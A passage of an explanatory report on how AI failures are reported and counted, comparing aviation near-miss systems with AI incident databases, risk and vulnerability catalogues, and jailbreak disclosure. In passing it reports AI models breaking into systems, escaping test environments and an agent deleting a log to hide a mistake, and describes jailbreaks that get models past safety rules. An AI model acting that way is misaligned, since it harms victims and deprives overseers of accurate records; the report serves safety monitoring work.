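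The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes, along with the agency's failure to review the route and to act on recommendations. It also blamed heavy reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to teach pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The 2013 near miss had given the FAA more than 11 years' warning, but the agency did not remove the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts until six weeks after the collision.

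### Why a count of reports is not a rate

ASRS reports alone would have suggested about one close call a year near the airport. Voluntary reports are good evidence that something has happened at least once, and often of why it happened, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens because some pilots do not notice a close call, regard it as normal or see no point in reporting it. The waiver may also skew the reports towards events for which the reporter fears a penalty. Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would give a reporting rate but would not correct for these problems.

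Trends in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. ASRS received 92,228 reports in 2015, according to NASA (2016), and an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an annual rate about 43% higher. ASRS also receives reports through the airlines' own programmes, so its total can rise without flying becoming more dangerous, if another airline joins or staff become more willing to report. A fall is also ambiguous. When reports to a voluntary programme for charter operators declined in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation suggested that safety might have improved, but cautioned that employees might be taking part less.

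Radar data can fill much of this gap because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. But they cannot show why two aircraft came close, and someone has to decide what distance counts as a close encounter. The FAA had no standard definition before the collision. The NTSB has recommended that it create one, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved.

### Reporting near misses in AI

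NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railways, and other US fields, including healthcare and cybersecurity, have built systems on the same model. AI companies could benefit as airlines did after TWA 514, because one company's near miss is a warning to its competitors. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was a warning to Anthropic. With a confidential system, an engineer could have reported a smaller warning sign much earlier, such as a supposedly isolated test machine that turned out to be online.

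To report a near miss, an AI engineer would first have to recognise it as one. Pilots learn shared procedures, so any of them can see that a plane at the wrong altitude is a mistake. AI developers have no comparable set of rules for what an agent may do during a test. Shared procedures would help, but developers can start reporting without perfect definitions. Pilots near Washington reported close calls without an official definition of "too close". The lack of a definition was mainly a problem for the people trying to count and compare the close calls.

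The trust that pilots place in confidential reporting would be harder to reproduce in AI. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, so removing a pilot's name usually protects the pilot. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a detailed account of a model escaping its test environment might reveal the company and even the team. Employees would therefore need protection from their employers as well as from the government. Some current proposals limit liability for companies that report, but this alone would not protect employees from their employers. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report hazards, because the same hazard could endanger them on their next flight, while an AI developer may bear little of the harm from a bad release.

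In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) suggested that anonymous submission could encourage people to report AI incidents. They also observed that AI failures tend to be specific to one system, and that explaining them may require details of its training data and later changes to the model. Anonymity and detail conflict, because the details can identify the reporter and nobody can ask an anonymous reporter for more. The ASRS method of taking a reporter's name, calling with any questions and then returning the name is a sensible compromise, provided that reporters trust whoever calls them.

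In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a two-tier system in which companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while reports of less serious harm would be voluntary. They argue that a broader duty could discourage cooperation or swamp the system with poor reports. They also doubt that government has the staff to run an elaborate system, and point out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

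Starting with a narrow reporting duty makes sense, but lawmakers can only list kinds of events they have already imagined. The first sign of an unknown threat would probably come in a voluntary report, if it came at all, and might look minor. The voluntary tier would therefore need to let people describe events in their own words and have experts read the reports, as ASRS does, rather than rely on a form with fixed categories.

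Gailmard and colleagues say that designers of such a system must specify who reports what, how and by when; who receives the information and how they use it; and what penalties and protections apply. The Washington collision is a good reason to add a deadline by which the recipient must act or explain in writing why not. Members of the controllers' working group recalled that senior FAA managers never told them why Route 4 had to stay where it was.

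## AI incident databases built from news reports

AI has nothing like the Aviation Safety Reporting System, so researchers who wanted a shared record of AI failures started from published news reports. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, recalled on the database's blog in June 2026 that companies had kept repeating mistakes because nobody had built a way to learn from earlier ones. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has a similar purpose but uses software for most of the work that human editors do at the database. Both usually record an event only after it has been in the news.

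### From submission to record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database by filling in a form with the source's web address, author, date and text. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a single source document, such as an article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of an event, and several reports can support it. In October 2025 the database held 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, an average of between four and five reports per incident.

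One example in the guide is an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case. An editor who receives an article about such a motion first searches the existing incidents for the firm, the case name and distinctive phrases. If the event is already there, the editor adds the article to it as another report. If not, the editor checks whether there was a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system helped cause harm or near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. The motion qualifies because it reached a court, where the errors burdened other people. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, editors would normally treat them as a product error and leave them out.

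The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using words such as "allegedly" where the facts are in dispute, and dates the incident to the day of the filing. In separate fields, the editor enters the AI system, its developer, the deployer who used it and the people it harmed. Here the firm would be the deployer, and the other parties to the case would be among those harmed. If nobody has disclosed which tool the lawyers used, the editor must not guess its developer from market share. After a final check, the editor publishes the record, which researchers may classify later.

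The guide counts fewer events as near misses than an aviation analyst might want. It includes cases where a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually excludes those where a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked as designed. ASRS would accept reports of both, and the second kind could show that a machine relies on its last safeguard too often.

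Editors classify vulnerabilities and laboratory demonstrations as "issues" rather than incidents until someone suffers harm or comes close to it. The adaptive worm built in Toronto would be an issue, while the break-ins by Claude models would be incidents. The issues are therefore also worth reading for early signs.

### From news article to automatic label

The OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same event and labels both the event and each article. The labels are the OECD's categories of "incident" and "hazard", plus "complementary information" for background such as a new policy or a response to an earlier event. AI also writes a summary and a reason for each label.

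For example, OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry from late June 2026, covers the US government's decision to limit three new models from OpenAI and Anthropic to approved partners. The software labelled the event a hazard because, according to the generated explanation, nobody had reported any harm but misuse of the models could plausibly cause some.

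The labels on the individual articles were less consistent. Of the first 28 in the entry, the software labelled 17 as hazards and 11 as complementary information. Two Brazilian websites, UOL and Terra, published articles with the same headline about Anthropic's limited release, but the software labelled one as complementary information and the other as a hazard. It also gave different labels to two Turkish articles with almost identical headlines. Either label is defensible, since a restriction is both a response to a danger and evidence that officials take the danger seriously. But any count of hazards depends on thousands of such choices, and small differences in wording seem enough to change them.

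An automated system can cover far more news than a few editors could read. The articles in this entry were in Portuguese, Spanish, German, French, Turkish and English, while *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that nearly all the sources in the AI Incident Database are in English. However, the entry gave nobody extra lead time, because the government had already acted and newspapers in several countries had reported it.

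### Size and growth

The two methods produce collections of very different sizes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, also covers matters such as job losses and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 entries from the repository.

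These totals cannot simply be added together. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three collections as they stood in early September 2026. They removed OECD entries that described no actual harm or did not involve AI, then combined records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 onwards, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

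The AI Incident Database gained fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index quoted by Globaia. TIME cautions that part of the rise reflects growing press attention. Editors also keep adding older incidents, so the figures for past years change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that its chart may therefore differ from the database's latest numbers. An apparent fall in the most recent year may disappear once editors add late reports.

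### When two events are one incident

If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors treat the investigation as part of the same incident. If the same system later harms someone else in a similar way, they can record a "variant" of the first incident. They could not do this for every error of a popular chatbot. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a rare fault can affect thousands of people when a product has millions of users.

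Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem. The database has entries for long-running Russian campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The deepfake has its own entry because journalists had documented it in enough detail. This makes the records more useful to readers but harder to count meaningfully, since one record may cover a single victim and another thousands.

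Allmendinger and colleagues used software to make similar decisions. They grouped records that had similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, then had a language model decide which ones described the same incident. They told the model to keep doubtful cases apart, because a wrong match would erase an incident. Missed matches leave duplicates that inflate the total, but this is the better error for a warning system.

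Dating an incident can be just as hard. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues found it unclear when the algorithm became part of the process. The harm also had no clear end, since many children went into foster care. The database treats the whole scandal as one incident.

The editors prefer to date an incident by the harmful event, or else by the earliest documented harm in a longer episode. If they can find neither date, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report. These later dates can make an old harm look like part of a recent rise in incidents.

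Sources may also be wrong or incomplete. Atherton and McGregor emphasise that the database records public allegations and does not rule on them. If later reporting undermines a claim that AI was involved, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, editors revise or remove the record. Some doubts cannot be resolved, because a company may not have kept the necessary logs and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. For early warning, it is sensible to accept allegations that are clearly marked as such, since a court's findings could take years.

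### Labels for harm and labels for causes

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, which are organised sets of labels that let researchers find and compare related incidents. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies incidents by the harm they cause. Another, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, covers their technical causes. The table shows how each might apply to the Dutch scandal. Its labels are illustrative and don't come from the database.

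| | CSET | GMF |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What harm occurred, and to whom? | What was the system for, how did it work and why did it fail? |
| Possible labels | Tangible harm: families lost money. Intangible harm: discrimination | Goal: detecting fraud. Method: an algorithm that scored applicants. Failure: bias in the data or design |
| Main uncertainty | How to judge harm that nobody can observe directly | Which technical fault was responsible |

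The GMF taxonomy marks each label as "known" or "potential" to show uncertainty. In the Dutch case, the goal could be labeled "known" and the exact failure only "potential". CSET's annotators refined their definitions and examples over several rounds but still sometimes disagreed, partly because intangible harm depends on social norms.

For early warning, knowing the cause of an incident is often more useful than knowing the harm. A bias that led to false accusations of fraud in one country could lead to refused loans in another, and a list organised by harm would separate the two. But outsiders usually know less about the cause. The GMF taxonomy also fits poorly when the technology works as intended, such as when a criminal uses a convincing deepfake in a scam.

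Classifying incidents by hand is slow. In 2024, when the database held just over 750 incidents, annotators had classified 214 with the CSET taxonomy and 188 with GMF. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* instead uses a language model to label every incident in the database by cause, type of risk and severity. MIT reports that the model's labels match a consensus of human experts about as often as two experts' labels match each other.

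The tracker classifies most recent incidents involving malicious people as fraud, scams or targeted attacks, and very few as cyberattacks. AI-assisted cyberattacks may be more common than these numbers suggest, because victims often keep break-ins quiet and many cannot tell whether the intruder used AI. A security team that set its priorities from these numbers would probably underestimate the risk to its own networks.

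### A cautious way to use the counts

The databases count incidents without measuring how much AI is used, so a rising count may mean only that more people are using AI. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method in which the analyst first asks how many harmful events occur in a given period among a specific group of people or systems exposed to a possible harm. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, compares how fast each has grown, and places the result in one of four categories.

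| Category | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or steady | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Falling or steady | Rising | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising or steady | Falling | Targeted measures |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or steady | Continue the current strategy |

Direct measurements are best. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst should give no estimate and call the question "unclassifiable". This would frustrate a policymaker, but it is more honest than choosing a category on almost no evidence.

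Uncertainty builds up quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that harmful events double from 100 to 200 a year while uses of a system grow from 1 million to 4 million. Harm per use has halved, so the category is "mitigating". Suppose also that each of the four estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three, at 95% confidence. If the errors are independent and follow the log-normal distribution that the method assumes, there is about a one in four chance that harm per use went up.

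Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to chatbots that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that those entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the 2025 entries drew on a professional association's warning and a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the increase therefore probably came from changes in what organisations published rather than in the chatbots.

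The method compares trends because a constant bias affects both periods equally and cancels out. But disclosure by a single company can change the bias from one year to the next, which is a serious problem for the method. The researchers rightly treat the database figures as a minimum and look for other evidence of the total.

### What journalists notice, and how late

News reports are a poor sample of AI failures. *From Incidents to Insights* observes that journalists favour surprising or controversial cases, and that people submit only a few of the incidents in the news to the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor expect rich countries and well-known companies to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented.

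The gap is especially large for AI agents that exceed their limits. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals, argues that news-based databases are likely to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. An agent that deletes a log to hide a mistake may be an important warning sign, but reporters are unlikely to cover it unless the company is famous.

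Companies' own disclosures seldom fill the gaps in news coverage. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. US law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and harm to other people often falls outside that requirement.

News reports also tend to appear late. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page defines reporting lag as the time between an incident's date and the publication of its first report. From the database's records, Abraham and colleagues calculated a mean lag of 170 days for self-driving incidents and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. These figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can greatly raise a mean. Deepfakes are plausibly reported sooner, though, because many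 cause harm by being seen in public, while a minor collision may come to light only through a later investigation.

In their merged data, Allmendinger and colleagues measured the delay between the start of a harm and the date under which a database listed the incident. Where they knew both dates, the median delay was 117 days, and the middle half of the delays ran from 5 to 485 days. Some of these harms, such as discrimination by a hiring system, had built up slowly before anyone could recognise them.

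Human editing adds to the delay. Reports can take days, weeks or months to enter a database, according to *Scheming in the wild*. The AI Incident Database publishes a summary of new incidents every few months, and the one for May to July 2026 appeared on 11 August. The OECD's software can probably process an article much sooner, but it cannot shorten the time before a journalist learns of the event.

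### Estimating what is missing from the lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating a total from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. For incidents, the formula is

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of incidents on both, and N is the estimated total.

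Suppose one database contains 200 incidents and another contains 300. The second includes 60 of the first one's incidents, or 30% of them. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The two databases together contain 440 different incidents, so 560 would be missing from both.

This works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Databases that rely on the same newspapers break this condition. Suppose again that 1,000 incidents occurred, but newspapers covered only 400 of them. One database includes 200 of the 400 and the other includes 300. If their selections are independent among the covered incidents, about 150 will be on both lists, and the formula gives 200 × 300 ÷ 150 = 400. That is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the 600 that no newspaper covered.

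Vivid stories lower the estimate further, because both databases are likely to include them, which increases the overlap. Mistakes in matching can raise it. If researchers failed to recognise 50 of the 150 shared incidents, they would count an overlap of 100 and estimate a total of 600. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel out and produce a believable number by accident.

A better second list would come from a source that does not depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or hospital records. Statistical models that use three or more lists can correct for some of the dependence between them. These models still cannot count incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list.

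### Warnings for the next user

The AI Incident Database is more useful to people who could still avoid a mistake than to those already suffering from it. A law firm about to buy a drafting tool can read about Sullivan & Cromwell's motion and require someone to check every citation. In August 2026 the database's blog described a project to match past incidents to planned uses of AI, which would save such a firm the search.

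A database's warnings can also spread quickly. Early in 2026 Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, wrote in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported, under a headline that mentioned a "study", that this fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues see this as a sign of how much the public wants such judgements and how carefully editors need to make them. The evidence could also become circular if readers take the Guardian article as independent confirmation of a claim that itself came from news reports.

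It is less clear whether companies act on the records. The database invites AI developers and deployers to respond to incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* found very few official responses. Allmendinger and colleagues identified 972 cases in which a company mentioned a type of AI risk in its securities filings for the first time. Only 6% of these first mentions came within a year of a similar incident involving the same company. Almost all of them (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT had made AI risk a common topic. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because companies may have fixed their products without telling investors.

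News-based databases are too slow for fast-moving security threats. Even Anthropic learned of the break-ins by Claude models only months after they began, so no journalist could have reported them in time to help the victims. On the AI Incident Database's blog, McGregor advised governments to start with reporting of AI security incidents.

Human editors are somewhat more likely than automatic labeling to capture an unfamiliar threat, because they describe each event in ordinary words and can accept one that fits no taxonomy. The AI Incident Database also has a map that places incidents with similar report texts close together. An isolated point might be the first case of a new kind of harm, or just an article with unusual wording. Someone has to read the report to find out which, as with an alert from an anomaly detector.

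## Catalogues of AI risks and AI vulnerabilities

Incident databases record only problems that have already occurred. Researchers and security specialists also keep catalogues of what could go wrong, which might provide a warning before the first incident. Some catalogues cover broad risks, such as fraud or loss of control, and others cover specific weaknesses and methods of attack.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

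Dozens of groups have published lists of AI risks, and they often use the same word for different risks. A "privacy" risk can be a model leaking personal data from its training text or a government using AI to watch its citizens. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combined these lists into one database, which the team still updates. By March 2026 it had 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

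The team searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers in April 2024, then followed up citations and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their choices and moved promising papers to the top. They stopped after 50 irrelevant papers in a row, which left 9,343 records unread. One of four papers they already knew to be relevant was still several thousand places further down the software's ranking. They switched to a different model, which found it almost immediately.

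The first round yielded 43 documents, 21 of them from the database search. Experts and members of the public have since proposed 122 more, of which 31 qualified. The repository therefore now relies on people to tell the team about new work.

The researchers copied each risk word for word from its source. The same danger can appear many times, so 1,725 is the number of entries, not distinct risks. They then classified the entries using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy covers who or what causes the risk (a human, an AI system or "other"), whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as "privacy and security", divided into 24 subdomains.

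For example, a criminal's use of a model to write malware would count as human, intentional and post-deployment, in the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons. The break-ins by Claude models would be harder to classify, because people's mistakes and the models' choices both contributed and the outcome was only partly intentional. "Other" might be the best label for both cause and intent. Coders chose "Other" as the cause for 21% of the risks they classified.

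The team built each taxonomy by starting with a published scheme, trying to code the entries with it, and revising it when some did not fit. The original domain scheme covered language models and had no suitable category for attacks on AI systems or for many failures of AI safety. This approach saves time, but the first scheme still influences which distinctions the final one emphasizes.

### How much a typical list leaves out

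The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual frameworks range from 1 to 20. A company that used an average one as its checklist would miss two-thirds of the subdomains. Some frameworks are deliberately narrow, such as those that deal only with language models. The 24 subdomains come from these same frameworks, so nobody knows what share of all AI risks the subdomains cover.

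Only 7% of frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 13% of the coded risks arise before deployment. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems could lead people to miss dangers that arise during development. The 2026 break-ins by Claude models and attack on Hugging Face support this warning, since they began in tests.

The first version of the repository, in August 2024, had about 770 entries, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Entries have more than doubled since then, but subdomains have increased only from 23 to 24, with the addition of multi-agent risks. The list of subdomains may be nearly complete, or its categories may be broad enough to cover almost any new risk. For example, the subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" could include many disasters that nobody has yet imagined, but it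 would not help anyone foresee them.

The repository's rules also make it slow to add new dangers. It excludes documents about a single category of risk, so a new threat described only in a specialised paper is left out until a broader framework includes it. The entries have no estimates of likelihood or severity. The repository is therefore most useful for checking a monitoring plan for omissions.

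### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, which runs the CVE list, also maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way to achieve that goal. Its case studies describe real attacks and research exercises step by step.

CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that most tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hacking methods, but two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access an attacker can get to a model, from sending it questions over the internet to holding a copy of its weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to rehearse on.

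One case study describes a fraud against a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that MITRE says caused over $77 million in losses. The attackers turned photographs of other people into videos and fed these to the system in place of the phone's camera feed. After logging in, they issued false invoices. A bank with a similar login could use the case to check whether its own system would accept such a video.

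ATLAS has grown quickly:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The 2021 figures come from a MITRE release note (2021) and the 2025 figures from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The latest counts of tactics and techniques come from CyberDefenders. The latest number of case studies comes from an undated page by EC-Council, a training company, whose other totals match that release. As with CVE, some of the growth reflects better record-keeping. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes an easier way to submit entries, monthly releases and a faster process for analysing major incidents.

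Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. Defenders have the most time to prepare for a feasible technique but the least reason to expect an attack that uses it. The KEV catalogue lists only vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks, so it gives defenders less time to prepare but more reason to expect an attack.

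New kinds of AI systems lead to new catalogue entries. In February 2026 the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The Center mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these techniques could also stop an unfamiliar attack that depends on it, much as a firewall rule could have stopped the SolarWinds code.

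In 2024, MITRE also started the AI Incident Sharing initiative, through which trusted contributors privately exchange anonymised reports of incidents that companies would not publish. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) compared it to CVE and to ASIAS, a programme that pools aviation safety data. The initiative could warn members earlier than a public case study would, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members share.

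### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is closer in form to the CVE list. Contributors submit weaknesses in AI systems, and each weakness gets a number and a short description. AVID's taxonomy covers ethical and performance problems as well as security, so the database can include a biased model that no one has attacked. One vulnerability can have several reports, just as one incident can in the AI Incident Database.

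AVID's website showed 13 vulnerabilities for 2022, 27 for 2023 and none for later years, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The CVE list gained more than 1,000 times that total in 2025 alone. AI models have certainly had more than 40 weaknesses, so the short list mostly shows how few people report them to AVID, and a developer who searched it and found nothing would learn very little.

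### Why model flaws fit CVE badly

Like prompt injection, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) may work only some of the time. Suppose one works 20% of the time, and the developer reduces this to 1% with more training. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Listing the new model as the "fixed" version in a vulnerability record would therefore mislead users, but listing the flaw as unfixed would leave out a real improvement.

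Checking a repair also takes many attempts. If the jailbreak fails 100 times in a row, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 straight failures.

The same flaw can affect models from many companies. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that got past safeguards, and some of them also worked on commercial models. Models released later might be vulnerable too, so a list of affected products would never be final.

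Developers can repair individual jailbreaks while the general weakness remains. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually deal with a jailbreak once they know about it, but they observe that researchers consistently find new ones. An early-warning system needs to record both the repair and the remaining weakness, because a customer who hears only about the repair may trust the model too much.

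Some model flaws fit the CVE catalogue. CVE-2019-20634 concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that revealed its scores in the hidden headers of messages. An attacker could collect the scores, train a copy of the filter and use the copy to design emails that would get through. The flaw affected an identifiable product, and the company could stop revealing the scores.

### From a proposal to a working form

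Researchers found that GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, would output pieces of its training text, including personal information, when asked to repeat a word endlessly. In 2025 some of them were among more than 30 researchers who proposed a better way to report such flaws, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. The lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West".

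*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* made three main proposals. Researchers would use a standard report form. Developers would run disclosure programmes that covered safety as well as security, and would promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith. A shared system would then pass each report to every company affected. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that many researchers currently report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that other developers' models share.

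The group has since built a version of the form and the shared system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, AVID and ATLAS. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, although the people who receive reports consider this essential for triage.

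Reporters using FLARE-AI first answer three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess or submit as evidence. If it involves such material, the reporter is directed to guidance on contacting the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients for the reporter to choose from.

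This design removes much of the repeated work, and its broad scope allows reports of flaws that fit no existing category. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports, which protects reporters and leaves less data to steal. But someone else then has to notice when five people report similar odd behaviour in five different models.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration in June 2026. Several organisations had agreed to connect to it, and security researchers had tried early versions with real flaws, but nobody had measured whether it increased reporting or sped up repairs. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. A form can send a report to the right recipient, but only companies and legislators can offer researchers legal protection or require a response.

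### Centres for sharing threat information

Banking, energy and other industries have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which competitors warn each other of attacks. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could not say when it would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

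A different centre already uses the name AI-ISAC. An association of information-sharing groups opened it at the Kennedy Space Center in October 2025, according to the press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (EIN Presswire, 2025). *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using existing centres. IT-ISAC has an interest in that answer, but a hospital under attack from an AI agent would probably contact people it already knows. A separate centre would make more sense for flaws in the models themselves, which a hospital cannot repair.

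In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities and coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, such as PHP2Shell, not flaws in AI models. Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center helped develop the FLARE-AI form, expects that the form could also supply reports to a planned federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. These plans still leave unclear who would be responsible for warning all the affected companies when a jailbreak works on several companies' models.

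### Estimating the chance of something new

No catalogue can include a threat that nobody has thought of, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how often new types will turn up. Alan Turing devised a method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

P(next case is of an unseen type) ≈ n₁ ÷ N

where N is the number of cases so far and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

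Removing one of the N cases at random shows why this works. Its type would be missing from the remaining list only if that type had appeared just once, and the chance of picking such a case is n₁ ÷ N. If the next case comes from the same source as the others, its type should be new about as often.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a database has 200 incidents of 30 types:

| Times a type has appeared | Number of types | Number of incidents |
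|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Three times or more | 13 | 178 |
| Total | 30 | 200 |

The estimate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%, so about three of the next 50 incidents should be of types missing from the database. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 1.5% to 10.5%. It also doesn't predict what the new types will be or how much harm they will do.

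The result depends heavily on how finely the editors divide incidents. If they sorted the same 200 into seven broad domains, each domain would probably contain several, and the estimate would be zero. If they treated every difference in detail as a new type, the estimate could approach 100%. An "other" category can also distort the result by hiding several new types under one label.

The estimate also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. Suppose that AI agents, which hardly existed when the 200 incidents occurred, now cause half of all incidents, and that 40% of those are of new types. If older systems still produce new types 6% of the time, the true chance that the next incident is of a new type is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 40%, or 23%. The original 200 incidents could not have revealed this. An analyst who kept adding new incidents to the old ones could easily miss the change at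 first, because the estimate would rise only slowly.

Selective reporting can raise or lower the estimate. If journalists focused on celebrity deepfakes and editors added 200 more of them to the invented database, the estimate would fall from 6% to 3%, although nobody would have learned anything about other threats. A preference for strange, one-off stories would raise it. Incidents that companies keep secret cannot appear in the database, so at best the estimate applies to the next *reported* incident. Attackers also do not choose their methods at random, and some look for methods that defenders have not listed.

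For similar reasons, the formula would not work on the MIT repository. Its entries are risks that authors chose to write about, often after reading each other's lists. AI welfare appears in only two of the 74 documents, which is evidence that authors have paid it little attention, not that problems might be rare.

An incident database with stable categories could still use the estimate by testing it. In the invented example, the editors would expect about three new types among the next 50 incidents. If they found 12, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and they would have good reason to suspect that the technology, its users or the reporting had changed. They would then need to read those 12 cases closely. The new types would already have caused some harm by then, but perhaps not yet on a large scale.

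## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before they are used

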